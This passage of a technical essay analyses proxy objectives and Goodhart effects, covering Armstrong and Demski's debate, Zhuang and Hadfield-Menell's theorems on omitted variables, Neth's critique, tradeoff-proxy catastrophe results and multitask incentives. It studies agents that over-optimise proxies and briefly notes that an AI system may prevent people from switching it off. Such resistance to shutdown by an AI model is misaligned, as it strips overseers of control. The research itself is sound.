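If a stiff variable needs 40 times as much of the budget as an ordinary one to reach the same level, the agent should protect stiff variables from the start. Protecting a single one lowers every level from 0.998 to 0.979, while neglecting it means a one-in-ten chance of scoring 0. Armstrong instead wrote that when stiff variables are few, the agent mostly neglects them and hopes that people don't care about any. The behaviour he described, with full protection from about 40 stiff variables onwards, appears if a stiff variable reaches only √*x*/40, and so needs 1,600 times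 as much of the budget. He may have run the calculation that way, in which case the common level at 40 stiff variables would be 0.12 instead of 0.62.

Armstrong mentioned a softened minimum as a less conservative option, and the geometric mean is one example. If the agent maximises the expected average of the logarithms, it divides its money in proportion to the chance that each variable matters, regardless of stiffness. The table shows the results with 40 stiff variables at forty times the cost.

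| What the agent maximises | Each known variable | Each ordinary uncertain variable | Each stiff variable | Expected mean of the 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.3 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 1.15 |
| Logarithm of the geometric mean | 3.1 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 1.05 |
| Minimum | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Maximizing the minimum instead of the mean raises the stiff variables to thirty times their level and lowers the expected mean by 46%. Most of that loss comes from the five variables that people certainly care about, which drop from 8.3 to 0.62. Armstrong thought the result much closer to what people would want, but the cautious agent serves them badly if they would rather have plenty of the five than a little of everything. Maximizing the logarithms lowers the mean by only 9% and raises the stiff variables to seven times their level under the mean.

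### When returns diminish and when wants do

Under diminishing marginal value, an extra unit of a good is worth more when the good is scarce, which protects the good in a way that diminishing returns cannot. The two lead to the same even split of a budget of 100 only if energy and the environment are independent.

Each unit of energy now destroys *a* units of environment. If only the returns to spending diminish, the agent maximises *E* + *C*, with *E* = √*x* and *C* = √*y* − *aE*. If only the marginal utility of each good diminishes, it maximises √*E* + √*C*, with *E* = *x* and *C* = *y* − *aE*. The table gives the optimal spending on energy in each case.

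| Environment destroyed per unit of energy | Spending if returns diminish | Spending if wants diminish |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 26.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 0 | 8.3 |

With diminishing returns alone, the agent stops producing energy once *a* reaches 1. If the agent values each additional unit of a good less as it gets more of that good, the first units of energy are worth far more than the plentiful environment they destroy, so the agent always produces some. A planner who sees an even split before a mine opens cannot tell which case applies, and so doesn't know how much the mine should produce.

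The way people combine goods also affects the best choice on the strip-mine frontier, where *a* = 0.5 and returns diminish. An agent that maximises the average produces 4.5 units of energy and keeps 6.7 of environment. Maximising the geometric mean gives 5.3 of energy and 5.9 of environment, and maximising the minimum gives 5.5 of each. The minimum is the most cautious objective, yet it leads to the most mining. It depends only on the lower good, which is energy under the other two objectives.

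### Can produced goods replace nature?

Economists debate the same question about whole countries. Under *weak sustainability*, a society can run down its natural wealth if its machines, buildings and other produced wealth grow enough to compensate. Supporters of *strong sustainability* hold that produced wealth cannot replace some of what nature provides, so a society has to preserve that part however much produced wealth it has. Applied to people's wants, weak sustainability requires a high elasticity of substitution between natural and produced goods, while strong sustainability requires a low one.

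*Global Evidence on the Income Elasticity of Willingness to Pay* (Drupp, Turk and colleagues, 2025) estimates the elasticity, σ, from *contingent valuation* studies, which are surveys that ask people how much they would pay for something without a market price, such as a cleaner river. If the elasticity is constant, the price people would pay for nature is proportional to the ratio of market goods to nature, raised to the power 1/σ. When incomes rise by 1% and nature stays the same, that price should rise by 1/σ%. Comparing how much people offer with how much they earn therefore gives an estimate of σ.

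Drupp and colleagues began with 2,174 articles and kept 1,165 after reading the abstracts. Of these, 396 reported both average income and average willingness to pay, giving 735 pairs of values from 74 countries. They regressed the logarithm of willingness to pay on the logarithm of income, controlling for features such as the survey method and the kind of ecosystem service. People with 10% more income were willing to pay about 6% more. The estimated elasticity was 0.59 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.72), which implies a σ of 1.70 (1.38 to 2.22).

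At that value, 9 units of energy and 1 of environment would be worth 3.8 on the scale used above, between the average of 5 and the geometric mean of 3. Market goods can make up for lost nature, but less easily as nature becomes scarcer.

Nature is becoming scarcer. Between 1993 and 2016, world output per person grew by 1.82% a year, while an index of forest area, wildlife, air quality and climate fell by 1.01% a year. Multiplying the gap of 2.83 percentage points by 0.59 gives a rise of about 1.7% a year in the value of ecosystem services relative to market goods.

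Small annual changes add up over the 100 years that the World Bank uses to value forests in its wealth accounts. The Bank keeps the value of a hectare constant after inflation, which in this model means treating forests and market goods as perfect substitutes. Using the surveys' forest estimate, a σ of about 1.5, would raise the present value of forest benefits other than timber by 40%. A σ of 1 would raise it by 72%, and a σ of 0.5, which some climate models assume, by about 280%.

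The estimate is less stable than its confidence interval suggests. With almost no control variables, the income elasticity falls to 0.38. It is 0.28 in Asia, 0.82 in Europe, and 1.91 in the highest-income quarter of the sample. The last figure would put σ at about 0.5. An earlier version of the study, *Limited Substitutability, Relative Price Changes and the Uplifting of Public Natural Capital*, used 861 pairs and found an elasticity of 0.8, which gives a σ of 1.25. Survey answers about hypothetical payments may also differ from what people would really pay. Drupp and colleagues mention an argument that such surveys understate the effect of income. If so, the true σ would be lower.

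A constant elasticity of substitution is an assumption. In *Limits to Substitution between Ecosystem Services and Manufactured Goods*, Drupp added a subsistence requirement, the minimum amount of nature people need. He found that the average elasticity started at about 2 and declined over time, bringing the goods closer to complements. As nature falls toward the minimum, the amount of market goods needed to make up for losing another unit of it rises without limit.

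These figures count against the extreme form of weak sustainability, because they are inconsistent with perfect substitution. They are much weaker evidence against strong sustainability. A σ of 1.7 implies that enough market goods could replace nature entirely, but surveys about a particular park or river provide little evidence about a world without parks or rivers. The estimates also cover only what people enjoy directly, not whether production in a factory or on a farm can continue without pollinators or clean water.

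### Averages against minimums

For cases where nobody knows how far one good can replace another, Armstrong preferred to average the possible utility functions, weighted by how likely each one is. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, he argued against using the minimum, though it may seem safer.

The mix can include goods that don't trade off smoothly. Armstrong distinguished variables that add value roughly in proportion to their level, necessities such as the existence of conscious minds, and variables such as suffering that become disastrous if they go too far in the wrong direction. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidate necessities are real and the agent can't tell which. Losing one candidate then removes a tenth of the expected value from the ordinary goods. Taking the minimum instead counts the loss of any candidate as the loss of a real necessity, even if only one in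 a trillion trillion is real.

Using the minimum also puts no limit on how much an agent will sacrifice to raise its lowest variable. An agent with 9 units of energy and 1 of environment would prefer 1.2 and 1.1, because the lowest value rises by 0.1, even though the average falls from 5 to 1.15.

Armstrong argued that any good reason for using a minimum is also information about what people want, so the agent can weigh it against other gains. He admitted that he had not fully proved this, and that minimums might be safer in practice if people overestimate how well they can describe their own preferences. In his model, errors in the numbers usually do limited harm, but putting a necessity in the wrong group can be very harmful, since the agent may then trade it away for ordinary goods.

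A commenter objected that someone might choose the unknown variables adversarially. In the commenter's example, an enemy has a known number of landmines to hide among many possible positions, and wants to maximise the chance that a vehicle drives over a live one. The driver can't assign a fixed probability to each position, because the enemy chooses positions with the driver's strategy in mind. The driver has to plan for the worst distribution of mines, and the commenter suggested that this looks much like taking a minimum.

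Suppose an enemy who can anticipate a driver's habits mines one of two roads. A driver who always takes the left road will hit the mine, and choosing at random halves that risk. A driver who thinks both roads are equally dangerous sees no reason to randomise, so the ordinary mix does miss something. But the objection supports taking a minimum over the enemy's possible strategies, not over goods. It gives no reason to hold energy and the environment at the same level when the only danger comes from geology rather than an enemy.

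Abram Demski raised a different objection in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. He asked why it should be safe to optimise an average of several utility functions that are only approximately right, if it is dangerous to optimise one. The probability of the true function sets the rate at which the agent will trade it against the others, but doesn't guarantee it a share of the resources. Unless that probability exceeds one half, the agent might drive the true utility to its minimum to reach an outcome that scores very well on all the other candidates.

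Demski also doubted that the candidates would include the true function, or that people have one. He thought that better knowledge of what people want justifies more optimisation, but never an unlimited amount. He pointed to *quantilization*, in which an agent picks at random from a top fraction of its options instead of always taking the best, as a way to adjust the amount of optimisation to that knowledge. Armstrong replied that he builds the utility function by a defined process, so the right answer is among the candidates by construction.

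Armstrong answered that the one-half threshold applies only if true utility is roughly linear in resources. If losing a key variable causes a steep loss of utility, the agent will avoid large losses even when they are unlikely. The strip-mine model supports this. Suppose the agent gives energy a weight of 0.9 and the environment 0.1. If it maximises the weighted sum of the goods, the environment falls to −3.8, below the default of 0. If it maximises the weighted sum of their logarithms, which fall without limit as a good approaches 0, the environment stays at 1.7.

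This protection comes from preferences, since both versions have the same budget, the same diminishing returns and the same mine. An agent that knows everything about production can therefore still choose either outcome. Demski agreed that further assumptions were necessary but hesitated to make them about resources. He preferred to look at how people or machines learn the candidate functions. Candidates that fit the same evidence should agree about a lot, which would make it hard to satisfy most of them while ruining one, though he doubted that this would be enough.

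## What happens to goods that the objective omits or weighs wrongly

Armstrong and Demski disagreed about an agent that considers many candidate descriptions of what people want. More often, people specify one objective that is far simpler than what they care about. Schools reward test scores although parents care about education, and governments aim for output growth although voters care about welfare. Such an objective may omit a good, or it may include every good but weigh them wrongly against each other.

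### Variables that the proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built their model to study objectives that leave something out. Each variable has a fixed lower bound, and raising any variable increases both true utility *U* and cost *C*. The single constraint is that the cost of a state may not exceed zero. A person gives a robot a proxy that omits at least one variable and rises with each of the others. The robot then changes the world gradually, passing only through feasible states, until the proxy is as high as it can go.

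They prove in Theorem 1 that if the world settles at some state, every variable the proxy omits is at its lower bound there. Suppose instead that the robot has settled at a state where the rivers, which the proxy ignores, are cleaner than their lower bound. Making them slightly dirtier frees part of the budget, because raising any variable uses more of it, and leaves the proxy unchanged. The robot can use the freed budget to raise a variable that the proxy counts. The new state is feasible and scores higher on the proxy, so the robot would not have settled at the old one.

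In one example, a recommendation website's true utility is the sum of revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being, whose squares may total at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each of the four is 5. If the designers can measure only revenue and engagement, and tell the system to maximise the sum of those two, it raises both to √50, or about 7.07, and reduces diversity and well-being to 0. True utility is then about 14.1.

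The decline may take a while to appear. If the website starts with revenue and engagement at 2 and the other two variables at 6, it uses 80 of the 100 units and has a total of 16. The system first uses the spare 20 units, which raises revenue and engagement to 3.7 each and the total to 19.5. If it then takes equally from diversity and well-being, it reaches the best state, with all four at 5, but continues past it because the proxy can still rise from 10 to 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted a similar path for their own starting point, with true utility rising, levelling off and then falling quickly.

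The sum of squares fits the model only for levels of zero or more. Below zero, the square grows as the level falls, so lowering well-being from 0 to −5 would use 25 units of the budget instead of freeing any. With lower bounds of −5, the system would still leave diversity and well-being at 0, and Theorem 1 would be false. The example therefore doesn't show how much damage the system would do if well-being could become negative.

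### How much harm an omission can do

Theorem 2 concerns the size of the loss. Name any level of true utility, however low. Under a certain condition, maximising any incomplete proxy ends below that level, as long as the lower bound of an omitted variable is low enough. The condition is that, for every number *u*, the set of states with

*C*(*s*) ≤ 0  and  *U*(*s*) ≥ *u*

is *compact*, which here means that the set includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity. Nobody can then push the world further and further in any direction without eventually exceeding the budget or making things worse than *u*. The definition ignores the lower bounds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse. If the set is not compact for some *u*, there is an incomplete proxy that the robot can maximise while true utility keeps returning to *u* or better.

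Two ways of allowing negative values in the website example show the condition's effect. If a variable at −*s* frees *s* units of budget, the set is compact, but if it frees *s*² units, the set is not. The table gives the total of all four variables after the system maximises revenue plus engagement.

| Lower bound of diversity and well-being | Total if −*s* frees *s* units | Total if −*s* frees *s*² units |
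|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| −10 | −4.5 | 4.5 |
| −100 | −175.5 | 0.5 |

In the compact version, further harm to the community brings in less and less extra revenue, so the total falls without limit. In the other version, revenue and engagement rise almost as fast as diversity and well-being fall, and the total never drops below zero.

Diminishing returns make the compact version more likely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of a variable as the true utility gained from a small increase, divided by the cost of that increase. For goods that depend only on spending, this is the weighted marginal return from the allocation rule. Suppose utility and cost are both sums with a separate term for each variable, and the marginal cost of raising a variable never approaches zero. The set is then compact if every sensitivity falls steadily towards zero as its variable grows.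 Diminishing returns thus protect only the goods that an objective includes. They make the outcome worse for an omitted good, because the agent keeps sacrificing it for smaller and smaller gains.

### Neth's objections

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts Theorem 1 but argues that compactness is the wrong test for when proxies do harm. His example has two variables, which could be happiness *x* and beauty *y*. Both have a lower bound of 0, true utility is *x* + *y*, and the constraint is

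2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The total is highest, at 6.64, when *x* and *y* are both 3.32. Suppose beauty (*y*) is hard to measure, so an agent maximises *x* alone. It raises *x* to 4.25, where 2ˣ is 19, and lowers *y* to 0, so the total falls to 4.25.

Someone who started at (3, 3), with a total of 6, has lost 1.75, while someone who started at (2, 2), with a total of 4, has gained 0.25. The set is compact in both cases, so compactness cannot explain why one person loses and the other gains. The person who started at (2, 2) avoids a loss because beauty cannot fall below 0. With a lower bound of −0.3, the final total would be 3.96, slightly less than at the start. With a bound of −10, it would be −5.7, because lowering beauty from 0 to −10 raises happiness by only 0.07.

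Neth also objects that requiring compactness rules out any true utility that is bounded below. He replaces the sum *x* + *y* with 1/(1 + *e*^−(*x* + *y*)), which always stays between 0 and 1. This ranks every state as before, so the agent still moves the person from (3, 3) to a worse state. But the set of affordable states that count as good enough is no longer compact. If *u* is 0, it includes every affordable state, and these extend downwards without limit.

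Both objections show that compactness is not a general explanation of harm from proxies. The theorem still holds, because a utility with a lower bound cannot become arbitrarily low. But planners want to know whether using the proxy will leave people worse off than they are now, and they rarely need to know whether harm could be unlimited.

Neth proposes two conditions that address this more directly:

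- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state where true utility is highest, at least one unmentioned variable is above its lower bound.
- *Actual Balance*: some unmentioned variable is above its lower bound at the start, and every feasible state with that variable at its lower bound is worse than the start.

Theorem 1 shows that every variable the objective omits ends at its lower bound. The agent therefore misses the best state if Minimal Balance holds, and ends in a worse state than it started in if Actual Balance holds. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from either starting state because beauty is 3.32 in the best state. Actual Balance holds only from (3, 3), because no feasible state without beauty has a total above 4.25.

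Neth also measures the loss in two ways. The "ideal proxy loss" is the gap between the best state and the one the proxy leads to, here 2.4, and is the most that anyone should give up to learn true utility and maximise it instead. The "actual proxy loss" compares the outcome with the starting state, so it is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2).

### Are the balance conditions plausible?

Neth supports Minimal Balance by imagining the variables as people bargaining over resources, some of whom are unrepresented. A good agreement would not leave all the unrepresented people with nothing. The argument is convincing when the proxy omits many goods or important ones, but less so when it omits only minor ones. For example, with logarithmic returns, an agent with a budget of 100 rightly spends nothing on a good whose weight is 0.005, so leaving that good out of the objective makes no difference.

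Actual Balance is based on the idea that the world is already fairly well rounded. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department can perhaps give up a little significance per paper in exchange for many more papers, but if the papers become worthless, no number of them can make up for the lost significance.

Whether Actual Balance holds depends on how far one good can replace another and on how much the agent can produce. In the example with happiness and beauty, suppose the budget rises from 20 to 65. The agent can then reach *x* = 6 with no beauty, which equals the total at (3, 3), so Actual Balance fails. If true utility were the product *xy*, the condition would hold at any budget, because a state without beauty would always be worth nothing. People who doubt that produced goods can replace nature therefore have more reason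 to accept the condition than people who think they can.

Actual Balance is also stricter than necessary. The website that started with a total of 16 ends at 14.1, so the proxy does harm. But this example doesn't satisfy the condition, because a state with no well-being and the other three variables at 5.8 would have a total of 17.3. The system never reaches that state because its proxy also omits diversity. It would be enough to require that every state with *all* the unmentioned variables at their lower bounds is worse than the start.

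The starting point matters a great deal in Armstrong's 2018 model too. Every variable starts at 0 with the budget unspent, so maximising the five known variables raises the mean of all 105 from 0 to 0.67. If people had already divided the budget evenly among the 105, maximising the same five would lower the mean from 3.1 to 0.67. When goods compete only through a budget, an incomplete proxy is much safer for spending new money than for reallocating money that already supports many goods.

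All of these results concern where the agent ends up and don't cover how long it takes to get there. An incomplete proxy can be useful for years before the losses outweigh the gains.

### When every good counts at the wrong rate

An agent that knew every variable in true utility could still misjudge how much of one good is worth giving up for another. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. It defines a *tradeoff proxy* as a continuous function that strictly increases with every variable in true utility. True utility has the same two properties, so the two functions can differ only in how they weigh the variables against each other.

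A proxy is "η-catastrophic" if the expected true utility ends up at η or below as the agent's power to optimise grows without limit, whatever the starting probabilities and method of optimisation. Under Theorem 6.1, a bounded feasible set has an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy if and only if true utility is η or less at some point on the Pareto frontier, which here includes points the agent can approach without reaching.

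A tradeoff proxy cannot be highest at a point inside the frontier, because another feasible point would have more of some variable and no less of any other. Cross and colleagues prove the converse by constructing, for any point on the frontier, a tradeoff proxy that is highest there. No feasible state has more of one variable than that point without having less of another, so they can draw a surface through the point that touches the feasible set nowhere else, and define the proxy as a rising function that is constant along that surface.

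On the square-root frontier, where *E*² + *C*² = 100, the proxy *E* + 0.01*C*² is highest at 10 units of energy (*E*) and no environment (*C*), so an agent that maximizes it sacrifices the environment completely. This happens even though the proxy rises with both goods when neither is negative. For example, moving from that point to 9 units of energy and 4.4 units of environment lowers the proxy from 10 to 9.2.

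Cross and colleagues give the example of a restaurant run by an agent that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Better ingredients mean fewer meals from the same budget. Some tradeoff proxies lead the agent to serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction entirely.

If the objective includes every variable, the agent still cannot end up inside the frontier. How much this guarantees depends on the frontier's worst point. The table compares three models from earlier sections, with true utility *E* + *C* and a budget of 100.

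| Link between energy and environment | Best total | Lowest total on the frontier | Environment at the high-energy end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit of forest adds half a unit of energy | 18.0 | 15.0 | 4.5 |
| Budget only | 14.1 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Each unit of energy destroys half a unit of environment | 11.2 | 5.0 | −5 |

The worst tradeoff proxy loses 17% of the best total when the forest helps the power station, 29% when the goods compete only for money, and 55% with the strip mine. The losses differ because direct damage adds points with lower totals to the frontier, while a helpful effect removes the points with the lowest totals.

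In the budget-only model, an agent whose objective omits the environment also ends up at the high-energy end. More generally, in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model with a bounded feasible set, an incomplete proxy leads to a point on the frontier, and by the theorem some complete proxy leads to the same point. Listing every variable therefore doesn't improve the worst case, though it may make the worst case much less likely.

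True utility rarely falls to its lowest feasible level. Cross and colleagues show that this can happen only if the feasible set has a point that no other point beats on every variable and that beats no other point on every variable. A rhombus tilted so that moving between two opposite corners trades one good for the other has such points. The quarter-disc doesn't, because an agent that produces nothing is worse off than one at either end of the frontier.

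### Existence and likelihood

Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that bad proxies exist. To say how likely training is to produce one, they would need a probability distribution over the possible proxies. One natural choice gives simpler functions a higher probability, but simplicity depends on the language used to describe the functions, and the choice of language can make the probability of a catastrophic proxy arbitrarily high or low.

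A crude distribution shows how far the typical loss can be from the worst one. Suppose the proxy is a weighted sum of energy and environment, and every angle of its weight vector, from all weight on energy to all weight on environment, is equally likely. The average loss is then about 10% on the budget-only frontier, compared with 29% in the worst case, and about 15% with the strip mine, compared with 55%. Even these averages assume that nobody knows anything about the right weights.

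Bad proxies are harder to rule out by comparing them with people's judgements of sample states. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings, one of which makes two trains collide. An agent that agrees with people about the other three settings but rates the collision highest passes a test that allows one disagreement in four. Cross and colleagues also prove that when the world varies continuously and the samples come from a probability density, no test of this kind that allows any disagreement is strict enough. A proxy can match true utility except for a high spike at the worst state, so narrow that samples almost never land on it. They admit that such a proxy is not particularly natural.

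A small error in the objective can keep an agent from ever reaching its goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a proxy that gives some reward to a state which is useful only as a step towards a goal. Suppose, for example, that reaching the goal earns 100 but is followed by 1,000 steps that earn nothing, so the agent averages about 0.1 per step. If the proxy awards 5 for each step spent in the intermediate state, the agent does much better by staying there and never reaches the goal. Overrating the intermediate state by only a twentieth of the goal's reward therefore causes another jump between corners of a flat-sided feasible set.

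Energy is a likely candidate for this mistake, since people want most of it for light, heat and transport rather than for itself.

### Updating the proxy

If a fixed proxy eventually fails, people could change it before it does. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a person who can replace the robot's proxy or switch the robot off at regular intervals. This isn't enough by itself, because in the worst case the robot destroys a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before the person can react. Only switching it off immediately is guaranteed to avoid a loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is *efficient*, meaning roughly that it lowers a variable missing from its proxy only as far as it must to raise the ones included.

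With an efficient robot, the proxy should consist of the variables with the highest sensitivities at the time. On the website, a variable at level *s* has a sensitivity of 1/(2*s*). At the start, this is 0.25 for revenue and engagement and about 0.08 for diversity and well-being, so the designers' proxy was initially good. Once all four variables reach 5, every sensitivity is 0.1, and the designers should switch the system off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated updates keep raising true utility until the sensitivities are equal, if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how often people update the proxy.

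The robot can reach the best state under a stronger assumption, that it can hold every unmentioned variable constant. The proxy then contains only the variables with the highest and lowest sensitivity. Suppose the four levels on the website are 1, 5, 5 and 7, for a total of 18. The robot leaves the two 5s alone, then lowers the 7 and raises the 1 until both are 5, which brings the total to 20.

Holding things constant can be harmful. A referee for the paper by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gave the example of a growing tree whose height the proxy omits. To keep that height constant, a robot would have to keep cutting the tree back.

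The same referee objected that working out the sensitivities requires knowing both true utility and the cost function, and that anyone who knew true utility could give it to the robot directly. Neth agrees and adds that every variable has to be measurable in principle, although people use proxies mainly because some can't be measured. He also notes that the proof relies on compactness.

These objections are strong against the full method but weaker against a modest version whose proxy contains only one variable. People then need to know which variable is currently the most sensitive, but not by how much. For example, a town may be fairly sure that its dirty water is a more urgent problem than its power supply without being able to put a number on either. It still has to notice when water is no longer the more urgent problem.

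### Stopping when things get worse

Neth discusses a less demanding strategy he calls "chill optimization". People maximise the best proxy they have as long as things seem to be improving, and stop when true utility begins to fall. They need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling.

In his example, this can work very well. Suppose the agent that started at (2, 2) uses up its spare budget before it gives up any beauty. Happiness rises to 4 while beauty stays at 2, for a total of 6. After that, every gain in happiness requires a larger loss of beauty, so the total starts to fall and people stop the agent. They keep 6, instead of the 4.25 that fully maximising the proxy would give. From (3, 3), the same rule gives 6.58, close to the best possible total of 6.64.

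Neth raises several difficulties. When true utility depends on things that nobody can measure, people may not know whether it is falling. The effects of a decision may appear years later. A natural disaster could make things worse while the proxy is still helping, and people would stop for the wrong reason. If the agent is an AI system, it may prevent people from switching it off.

Another difficulty is that stopping the strip mine doesn't undo its damage. If silt from the mine kills a river's fish all at once, people who stop mining at the first sign of harm have already lost 4 units of environment.

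Some of these problems disappear if people know in advance how wrong the proxy might be. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* tested agents in small simulated worlds, such as grids, trees and randomly generated environments. In 19.3% of them, true reward rose and then fell as the agent optimised a proxy harder. The paper derives a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall. However, the rule requires a limit on the angle between the true and proxy rewards, and an agent that follows it may stop much earlier than necessary.

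*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) examines how much information a proxy must contain. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes a catastrophe unless people have specified the proxy in astronomical detail. But however little information people can supply, some proxy improves on the present situation if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. This supports stopping early in principle, although it is another existence result and does not identify that proxy.

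### Using several proxies

Machine learning researchers sometimes require an agent to do well on every proxy in a set, which can protect against wrong weights. Suppose nobody knows whether energy should have a weight of 0.9 and the environment 0.1, or the reverse. On the square-root frontier, an agent that optimises for the wrong weights gets a true weighted sum of 2.0 out of a possible 9.1. An agent that maximises the lower of the two weighted sums chooses 7.1 units of each good and gets 7.1 in either case. This is about a fifth less than it could have got with the right weights, but it avoids the risk of losing more than three-quarters.

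Using several proxies helps much less when the objective omits a good. Neth points out that they can all miss a variable that nobody can measure. If one proxy for the website tracks revenue and another tracks engagement, their sum is the designers' original objective, and diversity and well-being still fall to 0. Another proxy helps only if it depends on something the others leave out.

### When the lower bound moves

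The theorems on omitted variables assume fixed lower bounds, but at the strip mine the lowest possible value of the environment is −*aE*, which falls as energy rises. Theorem 1 still holds, because if the environment is above its current lower bound, the agent can let it fall slightly and use the freed budget to produce more energy, which only lowers the bound further.

Theorem 2 must be read differently here, because the harm now depends on the damage per unit of energy and the size of the budget. Suppose true utility is *E* + *C* and the proxy is *E*. With a fixed lower bound of −20 for the environment, a budget of 100 gives a total of −10 and a budget of 400 gives 0, so a large enough budget offsets the damage. If each unit of energy instead destroys two units of environment, the same budgets give −10 and −20, so the omission does more harm as the budget grows.

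Neth's conditions still work if "at its lower bound" means as low as the other variables allow. With *a* = 0.5, the best such state has a total of 5, so anyone who starts with more than 5 will lose in the end. The tradeoff-proxy theorem needs no change, because it requires only a bounded feasible set and does not involve lower bounds.

Theorem 1 fails in the opposite case, where the omitted good helps the one in the proxy. If each unit of forest adds half a unit of energy, an agent that counts only energy keeps 4.5 units of forest, well above the lower bound of 0. The theorem assumes that cost rises with every variable, but when there is very little forest, planting more lowers the cost of producing a given amount of energy. Another referee for the paper by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell complained that this kind of assumption was "doing a lot of work".

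Interdependence between goods affects the remedy of holding the omitted variable constant more than it affects the others. When goods compete only for money, an agent can keep the environment at 5 by spending 25 on it, which leaves enough for 8.7 units of energy. At the strip mine, with *a* = 0.5, the agent must also repair the damage from mining, so keeping the environment at 5 takes 64 and leaves enough for only 6 units of energy. The agent can do this only if someone measures the environment, even though the proxy omits it.

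## How trade-offs are detected, and what experiments with paid work show

The models so far assumed a known relationship between the goods. In practice, people usually have to find out from data whether raising one good lowers another. This is hard because goods that compete for a budget often rise together.

### Why competing goods can rise together

A fish that puts more of its food into growth has less left for eggs. Yet a biologist who nets a hundred fish may find that the biggest also carry the most eggs, because they ate more. In 1986, the biologists van Noordwijk and de Jong described this problem with what is now called the Y model, in which a single supply of resources branches into two uses. Similarly, a rich country can afford both more electricity and cleaner rivers than a poor one, although each has to divide its budget between power stations and water treatment.

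Let *A* be an individual's budget and *B* the share of it that goes to one good, which leaves 1 − *B* for the other. With constant returns, the two goods reach the levels

*X* = *AB*  and  *Y* = *A*(1 − *B*)

For each individual, another unit of *X* means one less of *Y*. Across individuals, the *covariance* of *X* and *Y* is positive if those with more of one good tend to have more of the other, and negative if they tend to have less. It equals the mean of the product *XY* minus the product of the two means.

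Suppose that *A* and *B* are independent, so the size of a budget reveals nothing about how its owner divides it. Write *a* and *b* for their means. The mean of *A*² is then *a*² + var(*A*), and the mean of *B*(1 − *B*) is *b*(1 − *b*) − var(*B*), so

cov(*X*, *Y*) = (*a*² + var(*A*)) × (*b*(1 − *b*) − var(*B*)) − *a*²*b*(1 − *b*)

Multiplying this out leaves

cov(*X*, *Y*) = var(*A*) × *b*(1 − *b*) − var(*B*) × (*a*² + var(*A*))

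Differences in budget size make the covariance more positive, as long as the shares don't vary too widely. Differences in how individuals divide their budgets make it more negative. The table shows the result when the mean budget is 100, the mean share is 0.5 and the shares have a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Standard deviation of budgets | Covariance of the two goods | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
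| 0 | −100 | −1 |
| 10 | −76 | −0.60 |
| 20 | −4 | −0.02 |
| 30 | +116 | +0.35 |

Every individual in the table faces the same one-for-one trade-off. Someone who looked only at the correlations would conclude that the goods conflict in the second row, are unrelated in the third, and reinforce each other in the fourth.

Budgets and shares often depend on each other too. Suppose one country has a budget of 80 and spends 60 on energy and 20 on the environment, while another has 120 and spends 60 on each. Energy spending is the same in both, so its covariance with environmental spending is zero, even though each country could raise its energy supply only by cutting environmental spending.

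### Holding the budget fixed

One remedy is to compare individuals with the same budget. This works if researchers can measure budgets well, but a rough measure may not be enough. Suppose budgets have a standard deviation of 30, and an income survey sorts people into groups within which the standard deviation is still 20. The covariance inside each group is about −4, so the trade-off remains very hard to detect.

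Using the total of the two goods as a stand-in for the budget is also a mistake. Even if pupils' marks in mathematics and reading were unrelated overall, among pupils whose two marks add up to 120, those with higher marks in mathematics must have lower marks in reading. This follows from the fixed total, whether or not the subjects compete for pupils' time. Researchers therefore have to measure the budget separately from the goods, for example in hours or money.

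Researchers often can't measure the budget directly, since nobody knows exactly how much effort, for example, a pupil has available. Instead, they can change the reward for one good at random. If a coin toss decides who gets the reward, the two groups start with similar budgets on average.

If the reward raises the average share spent on *X* from 0.5 to 0.6 in the population whose budgets have a standard deviation of 30, average *X* rises from 50 to 60 and average *Y* falls from 50 to 40. Comparing the rewarded and unrewarded groups therefore reveals the trade-off. Within the rewarded group, however, the covariance is still +107, so people with more of one good still tend to have more of the other. If mathematics and reading trade off in the same way, a school that pays for mathematics in the hope of improving both would lower reading, even if the two are positively correlated across students.

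Random rewards can hide a trade-off because they can enlarge the budget as well as redirect it. If the reward also makes people work a quarter harder, the average budget rises from 100 to 125, *X* goes up to 75, and *Y* stays at 50. The experiment then finds no loss of *Y*, although anyone in the rewarded group could still have had more *Y* by accepting less *X*.

### Paying for one task out of two

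*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out a detailed economic theory of what happens when an employer rewards only some of a worker's tasks. It begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill pupils in the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing.

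Let *t*₁ be a teacher's effort on tested skills and *t*₂ the effort on everything else. The school pays *p* for each unit of *t*₁ and cannot measure *t*₂. Suppose the teacher also cares about the untested skills, so a unit of *t*₂ is worth 1 to them without any pay. Effort is tiring, and its cost is

½(*t*₁² + *t*₂²) + 0.5*t*₁*t*₂

The product at the end makes the tasks compete, because more effort on one makes each further unit of effort on the other more tiring. The teacher adds effort to each task until its reward no longer exceeds its extra cost:

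*t*₁ + 0.5*t*₂ = *p*  and  *t*₂ + 0.5*t*₁ = 1

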